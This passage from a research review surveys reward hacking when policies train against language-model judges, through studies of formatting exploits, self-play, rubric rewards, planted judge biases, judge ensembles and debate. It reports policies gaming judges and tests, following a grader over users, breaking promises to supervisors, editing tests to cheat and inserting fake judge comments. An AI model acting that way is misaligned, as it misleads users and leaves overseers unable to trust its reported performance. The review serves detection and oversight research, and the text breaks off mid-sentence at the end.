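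In all 12 main runs where a policy learned to exploit the judge, it first learned the trick with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs was this also the trick that the judge accepted most often. A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether a policy would exploit it. Policies exploited one judge with 98% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the model it was fine-tuned from, which had 93% accuracy, in one of three.

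The researchers had to plant the tricks in the policy's fine-tuning data because the unmodified policy rarely used them. They also knew in advance which tricks to look for. Nobody could have listed the Llama policy's invented rules before training, so exposure is more useful for explaining why test sets fail than for replacing them.

Gupta and Joshi found the same problem in the wider literature, where almost every error rate for automatic checkers was measured on a fixed set of outputs, not on the changing outputs of a policy in training. In one study they cite, a checker without access to the correct answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

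### What a stronger judge can miss

Researchers often treat a more capable model's judgments as ground truth because they expect it to detect when a policy exploits a weaker judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this more capable model, the gold judge, did detect the exploitation when the training judges answered without reasoning first. But when the training judges reasoned, the policy exploited the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1.

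Comparing two judges can't reveal annotator mismatch that they share, so falling gold scores are more informative than rising ones. A fall shows that the policy has learned something specific to the training judge, whereas a rise could mean either that the policy has improved or that it has found a weakness common to both judges.

### Wrong answers in a better format

When questions have known answers, researchers can check a policy without people or a second judge. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, accidentally found reward hacking this way during 16 training runs for a project on teaching models when to decline a question. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on general-knowledge questions from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o was given the correct answer to each question and judged whether the model's answer matched it.

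Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred more, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct jumped from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions the model hadn't trained on. On HotpotQA, the share rose from about 30% to 95%.

At the end of training, Su checked whether responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions contained the correct answer or its main words. GPT-4o marked 47 of the responses (31.3%) correct, but about 40 of those did not contain the answer. Across the whole sample, 6.7% of responses contained it, slightly fewer than the 8% before training. Su's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, but the table shows it is a share of all responses. The post doesn't explain why the judged accuracy is so much lower in this sample than on the training curve. With either judged accuracy figure,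 most of the answers the judge accepted were wrong.

The model had changed how it presented its answers, and now wrote longer responses with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of supposed background. When Su had GPT-4o judge the same responses five times, the share it marked correct varied by less than a percentage point around its average, so the error was consistent rather than random.

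To test whether formatting alone could mislead the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure the untrained model's responses without changing the answers. The untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20% when a stronger model did the restructuring. This suggests that formatting matters, but the restructuring may also have introduced correct answers, and Su doesn't report how many restructured responses contained them. Even if formatting caused the whole rise, it would explain only part of the trained model's 31.3%.

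Su later gave the judge much shorter instructions and saw no further hacking in many more runs. That is encouraging, but the judge had also used the original instructions in 11 other runs without visible trouble. When a policy finds an exploit so rarely, several clean runs are weak evidence that a judge is safe.

The experiment measures accuracy, not preference. Anyone who knew the correct answers would reject the responses that GPT-4o wrongly accepted. But AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers also tended to prefer responses containing lists, so a policy like this one could please raters who don't know the answers while misinforming them.

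### Self-play against a hidden answer key

A policy can also act as its own judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with an answer key that was not used in training.

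The judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%. True accuracy stayed at about 20%. To describe the gap, let $a$ be the policy's true accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

Before training, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and the gap was 51 points. After training, it accepted 91% of them in one run, and the gap averaged 74 points over three runs, close to the limit of about 80.

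The result also depends heavily on the task. Zhou prevented the policy from reasoning before it answered, to keep its accuracy low. When the policy could reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a similar test, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The danger is greatest where the policy is usually wrong, because it then has more wrong answers to make convincing.

As a control, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by three points, and the judge's pass rate did not rise by more. In Wang's experiments, judge rewards never raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four points, even though the judges accepted more answers in every case where Wang recorded their acceptance rate. In a similar control, rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five points but brought the smaller one no detectable gain. The judges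 were therefore at least partly responsible for the lack of progress, but weak policies and short training also contributed.

Zhou's policy also became more convincing to judges it had never trained against. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 57% after. A Gemma judge went from 76% to 92%, and a larger Qwen judge from 57% to 77%. The accepted answers had wrong arithmetic but were well structured and, on average, shorter than before, with no formatting tricks. This supports the same lesson as the Llama policy's refusals, but the standard here is whether an answer is correct, which is objective, rather than the researchers' opinion.

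The judges could have done better with a different procedure. The original judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution before deciding. When Zhou made it write down its own final answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. The model could solve 93% of the problems by itself but tended to accept whatever solution it saw. This fix requires that the judge can solve the task and that the task has one right answer, so it doesn't carry over directly to essays or advice.

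As in Su's runs, whether the policy exploited the judge varied by chance from one run to the next. Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise.

Zhou's answer key provides no evidence about tasks where people differ in taste. On mathematics, people who check the working would presumably agree with the key, but raters in a hurry might not. Zhou cites earlier research in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them.

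### Siding with the grader

The policies described so far learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges they trained against. A policy could also learn a more general strategy: work out what a grader rewards and provide it. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a policy that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to help its user behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

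Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader of its code rewards one style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If $f$ is the style in question, the measure is

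$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the users want it}$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had no other reason to favour one. Beliefs planted this way also seem less likely to make the model suspect a test than stating the grader's preference in the prompt. When the preference was in the prompt, models sometimes recognized a test and sided with the user because they expected a grader to reward that.

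The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed much less. The trend was weak or unclear on some tasks.

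The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also describes an honesty test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when it supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
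| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the belief that changed its behaviour was that the grader rewards honesty. It could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

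Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. After that training, the average grader gap on one coding style was higher for both models, rising from 33 to 86 percentage points for one and from 2 to 15 for the other. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned more than that particular trick.

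These results show whether a policy favors its grader or its users when it believes the two disagree. They don't show what people prefer, because the researchers invented the users' preferences, and few real users care which quotation marks appear in their code. The grader in the documents was an automated code grader, not a simulated annotator, and the evidence for a trend over training comes from a single run and mostly short coding tasks. But if policies trained on a simulated annotator's verdicts develop the same tendency, they could infer where the annotator disagrees with people and follow the annotator, without having to discover those disagreements by trial and error.

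## Judges that grade against a checklist

A judge's overall score doesn't show which part of a response earned it. Many developers now have the judge use a rubric instead, so each reward comes with a verdict on every criterion. Researchers can then check whether the judge misapplied the criteria or the criteria left out something people care about. Both are forms of annotator mismatch, but a better judge corrects only the misapplied criteria.

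### How criteria become a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, usually with a reference answer as a guide. The model labelled each criterion, and the label determined its weight $w_j$: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A judge marks each criterion as met ($c_j = 1$) or not met ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

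$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The table applies an invented rubric to two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor urgently | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Lists other warning signs | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
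| Suggests frequent feeds | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests light clothing | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | 3.9 in total | 1.9/3.9 = 0.49 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 |

The long answer wins even though it omits what the parent most needs to know. Every verdict in the table is correct, but the rubric lets minor criteria make up for the essential one, which would need a weight above 2 to reverse the result. The rubric also doesn't penalize rambling or invented facts.

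A judge error is a different problem. If the long answer mentions in passing that doctors often see feverish babies, a careless judge might count the first criterion as met and raise the reward to 1.

Rubrics help judges. Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that medical practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had the rubric, and small judges improved the most. But the test used fixed pairs, and agreement on those has been a poor predictor of what happens once a policy trains against a judge.

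### New credit that a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied judge error and incomplete rubrics separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

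A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that were not used in training graded the same responses against the same rubrics. On the untrained policy's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92% of the criteria in each field.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

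$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as rejected.

| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
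|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, the whole panel rejected most of the credit the policy was newly earning. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Their medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

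The rate could also rise because some verdicts change by chance between checks, and these changes make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. But chance changes alone would leave the judge's total reward flat, and GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. The policy did improve at first in the medical run, where the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 before slipping to 0.36 by step 450.

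The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, then sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36% of cases the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, such as two examples when the criterion asked for three. In 35% it credited something the response only implied. In the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the precise claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

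Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence in longer runs with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. On a separate medical benchmark, the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion always counted toward the reward, reduced that fall to 18 and 16 points respectively.

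### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

A stronger judge largely stopped the growth in false credit, but that didn't make the responses better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original policy on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

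Without the rubric, the models also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The content of the rubrics may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content, which is harder to cover in a rubric because nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance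 criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. Responses nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

This evidence is correlational, and the instructions for the rubric-free comparison may have influenced its result. The models had to count false claims and rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original policy's shorter answers.

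*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a more specific cause, the weighted sum. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics. The model's coverage, its score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness, its score on separate criteria that physicians had written, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

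Before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then trained new policies on the same criteria but combined the verdicts differently.

| Reward | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|
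| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Credit only when a whole group of criteria is met | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 |

Adding up separate criteria therefore accounts for at least a third of the loss, and length alone for almost none. But even the best of these policies scored far below the untrained model's 54.1, so missing criteria may well explain much of the rest. Appropriateness also fell early, from 56 to 36 in the first 50 of 300 steps in a repeat of the weighted-sum runs, so a developer who waited for signs of late overoptimization would have missed most of the decline.

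Language models produced all these scores, and judges without a rubric can disagree widely. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model's answers. A rubric-free judgment from one model is therefore weak evidence of what people would choose. The agreement among Mahmoud and colleagues' three panel models is better evidence, though those models could share a preference that people don't have.

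Rubric training can also produce results that people like. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans. The project limited the length of the plans because early runs had produced much longer ones. It also withheld credit for a criterion if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general rules, such as having no overlooked flaws. These rules cover some of what a list of desired content leaves out. The experts approved 84% of the rubric items. They didn't rate a model trained without the length limit and general rules, so their ratings don't measure how much these safeguards helped.

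### How the panel compares with human graders

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's grades with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain as met or not met. They scored the panel by macro-F1, which averages a grader's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, counting both false alarms and misses. A perfect grader scores 100.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
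|---|---|---|
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Whole panel rejects | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The strong judge matched the experts as well as the panel members did, so when the panel rejects credit that the strong judge gave, the experts might side with either. The 15–28% exploitation rates in the strong-judge runs may therefore partly reflect the panel's mistakes. The researchers describe their rates as a lower bound on what human graders would find, but with an F1 near 80 that isn't guaranteed, because the experts would credit some of the criteria that the whole panel rejects. The rise in exploitation under the weak judge is more convincing, since a constant error in the panel couldn't produce it.

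The experts had graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. No people rated the trained policies, with or without a rubric, so the claim that the policies' overall quality fell rests on judgments from the three panel models. The results also come from single training runs, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found each token of those responses with the rubric present and with it removed. The self-internalization gap is the difference between the average log-probabilities:

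$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

If the averages are −1.5 without the rubric and −1.2 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary responses become more like those it would write if it were given the rubric.

Those rubric-guided responses make a good target. Even before training, the panel gave the medical policy 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with it, and the rubric-guided responses stayed at least that good throughout training. If the policy learns tricks that only the training judge rewards, its ordinary responses stop moving toward this target.

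In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. Under the weak judge, this happened partway through training, but the judge's own reward was highest at or near the end, so tracking it would not have prompted an earlier stop. Across three sizes of medical policy, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, while stopping when the judge's reward was highest would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

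However, the signal can show only that the policy has stopped getting better at following the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of medical training, so a developer relying on this signal would have kept training. Yet the panel models, which judged without the rubric, rated the resulting policy one point worse than the original.

### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have many weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed that plants a single known weakness. One copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model grades each response against the rubric, which gives a clean reward between 0 and 1. A second copy checks for one irrelevant feature and adds a 0.5 bonus if it finds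 it.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each of four planted biases, on both instruction-following and medical prompts. They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction following | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
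| Warm closing phrases | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A fixed three-part format | Step 301 | Not exploited |

Policies usually exploited a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good responses. The researchers measured this by dividing the odds of finding the feature in good responses by the odds of finding it in poor ones, over the first 60 steps. The ratio was 0.53 and 0.57 for the two self-praise runs, which took longest, and between 0.91 and 1.09 for the three fastest. A feature that accompanies good responses spreads along with them, even before the policy responds to the bonus. With only six runs, the pattern is plausible but not established.

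The researchers attribute the two unexploited cases to how rarely the features appeared in those tasks. This fits the earlier finding that policies exploit a loophole only if they encounter it often enough. With longer training, the policies might still have exploited both.

Once a policy discovered a bias, exploitation usually spread quickly. The exception was the three-part format, which the model produced only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made policies discover the format sooner, but it didn't spread any faster afterwards.

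Self-praise was the slowest of the four planted biases to appear, and it did the most damage. On a medical benchmark, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for a policy trained without any planted bias. A short training run could have missed the most harmful bias.

Self-praise also arises without anyone planting it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose responses increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing. The judge could still score these responses highly. By step 600, all eight responses received full credit on 41% of prompts, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between them.

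### Detecting when exploitation begins

CHERRL records when each exploit began, so it can be used to test exploit detectors. Wang and colleagues gave a language model agent the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from each run, but not the clean reward or the planted bias. The agent compares early and late responses, guesses a shortcut, counts how often it appears and narrows down when it started.

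| Run | Exploitation began | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, closing phrases | 68 | 75 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 383 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 |

The agent's dates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where exploitation grew so gradually that any date between steps 301 and 443 is defensible. A general coding agent built on the same model was off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor that judged each sampled step separately missed three of the six runs, because a cheerful closing phrase looks harmless until one sees it spread to nearly every response. The agent's analysis cost about five cents per run.

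But all six runs contained an exploit, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also sometimes got the date nearly right but the cause wrong, as when it described the warm closing phrases as padding with commentary. The planted features were also easy to count, whereas an answer that buries urgent advice under correct but unnecessary detail has no telltale phrase to count.

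CHERRL uses the clean judge as its standard of quality. Two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That supports using the judge as a reference for these crude exploits, but it doesn't show whether people would still agree with the clean judge about a policy that had learned to satisfy it.

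## Whether automated checks can replace a human check

Asking people to rate every checkpoint is expensive, so developers add automated safeguards. They average several judges' scores, check results with a judge not used in training, have a critic argue against each response, alter responses to see what the judge rewards, or limit how far the policy may train. These safeguards catch many errors specific to one judge or reward model. None of them can reveal a preference that all the models involved share but people don't.

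### Averaging several judges

Suppose $k$ judges score a response. Each judge's error has a part $c$ that all of them share and a part $u_j$ of its own:

$$e_j = c + u_j, \qquad \bar e = c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j$$

Averaging shrinks the individual parts but leaves $c$ untouched. If every judge gives a padded summary one point too many, so does their average.

If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

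$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k}$$

Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This number can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 2.

Two papers measured these correlations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used response pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that specifies which response is better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked judges whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

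| Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Limit for any number of such judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier judges | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Kohli, nine judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The three frontier judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right on 91–93% of pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models from the same developer share more errors. Hossain and colleagues saw little of this effect among frontier judges, so using judges from several companies may no longer help much. Mixing frontier and open-weight judges reduced the correlation, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the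 three frontier judges.

Kohli found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. Even when the judges were unanimous, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time.

The formula also shows how much a panel can help best-of-n sampling. In the earlier example, where human value and judge error had equal variance, best-of-16 with one judge raised human value by 1.25. Ten judges with independent errors would raise it by 1.69. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, ten judges would raise it by 1.40, and no number of judges could raise it by more than 1.42. These figures are rough because the measured correlations are for right-or-wrong verdicts, not scores.

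The correlations were also measured on ordinary responses. A policy trained against the judges' average score gains little from errors that cancel out and the most from errors the judges share. The judges' errors are therefore probably more correlated on the policy's later responses than on any fixed test set.

### Ensembles in training

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed policies exploiting such shared errors. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human preferences. The 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary responses. But when picking the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

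Ensembles of five reward models worked better when each member came from a different pretraining run. In best-of-n summarization, such an ensemble achieved a win rate of 90% over the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for a typical single reward model. A larger reward model picked the winner in each comparison.

The ensembles still didn't eliminate reward hacking, a more negative result than Coste and colleagues got with simulated labels. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the policy's outputs changed in ways that every member of the ensemble rewarded. About half of its answers in one task contained lists, and its summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.

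The preference for lists probably didn't come from the labels. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data contained lists, among both those labellers preferred and those they rejected. The reward models seem to have made the same error on responses unlike their training data. So reward models can also share errors, even when the labels are sound.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that without further assumptions, the judges' scores alone can't reveal errors that all the judges share. Disagreement between judges reveals only their individual errors. Suppose every judge gives a padded summary 8 points and a plain one 7. The padded summary may really be a point better, or the two may be equally good and every judge overrates padding by a point. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart.

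Afrin and Shihab also had five reward models choose among 32 answers, all written by a very weak model, to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging the five models' scores increased the share of correct choices by about three percentage points over a single reward model. More elaborate rules, such as taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement, did not reliably beat the plain average. The average still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32.

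### A judge kept out of training

A held-out judge can expose errors specific to the training judge, as long as the two aren't too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with the larger reward model, which was fitted to the same preference data as the ensemble, and with PaLM 2, which had not been fitted to those data. PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking.

Training a judge on separate data doesn't guarantee that it will catch these failures either, since the policy that learned to refuse ordinary requests also fooled the gold judge and GPT-4.1. Using a different type of model as the judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that LLM judges repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a different class of automated grader, though some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

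Afrin and Shihab also point out that if a held-out judge underrates a response, all the other judges will appear to overrate it, so the held-out judge's own error looks like an error the panel shares. Two held-out judges with unrelated errors would solve this. But the two that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of only 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

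Developers can also overestimate how much evidence a held-out panel provides. Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of testing whether one set of responses was better than another, using ten judges and 100 pairs of responses. In up to 28% of cases, treating each of the 1,000 votes as a separate observation gave a significant result, but treating each pair as one observation did not.

### Giving the judge an opponent's argument

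Debate gives the judge an argument against the response instead of more votes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A solver writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a judge decides whether the final answer is correct.

One policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both roles, solver and critic. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. It judged each debate eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts, $r$. The critic received $1 - r$. In the baseline, the judge saw the solution without criticism. A third version replaced the judge with the known answers, to give a rough upper limit on how much a judge-trained policy could improve.

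| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Holds steady |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

The researchers could measure the effect in mathematics because they could check every verdict against an answer the judge never saw. Without those answers, the baseline would have looked like a success, because its reward kept rising even on held-out problems. Meanwhile, its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to correctness.

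Debate raised peak accuracy by about two points, closing 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. The researchers put a 99.9% probability on debate having the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The steadiness after the peak is more useful in practice, since a developer without the correct answers can't tell where the peak was. Some of that steadiness may come from gentler training, as debate used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver. But the solver seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, so its accuracy had plenty of time to fall.

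The baseline policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver didn't learn to insert these comments when a critic was present.

But the critic also exploited weaknesses in the judge. In early experiments it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, it quibbled over the wording of problems, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. It invented quotations from the solver when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. Letting the solver reply made up for much of that judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think a debate policy will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

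### Whether debate extends to matters of taste

Debate should help most when a judge overlooks a fault, such as an arithmetic slip, that it would recognize once someone pointed it out. Debate is much less able to correct the judge's preferences, because the critic's reward comes from the judge, and the critic gains nothing by raising a fault that the judge doesn't consider a fault. If the judge favors padding, complaining about it won't win the debate, and the solver can keep adding it.

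Open-ended responses also contain factual claims and reasoning that a critic could usefully challenge, but Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it harder there than in mathematics to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. They also tested a judge that compared two solutions, the usual format for questions of taste. The policy exploited this judge faster than one that assessed a single solution, because its choices between solutions depended on things other than correctness.

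Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggest testing debate on such tasks with a stronger held-out judge in place of known answers. That test could show whether debate protects a weaker judge, but not whether people like the results. In their plan, people still design the debate's rules and audit its results, but no longer rate individual responses.

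### Altering responses to find gains that depend on style

A stress test changes one aspect of a response and watches the judge's score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make two sets of altered responses. One set changes only the format, for instance by removing headings or turning paragraphs into bullet points. The other keeps the format but paraphrases the text or extracts its main points. If $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ are the average falls in score, the test calculates

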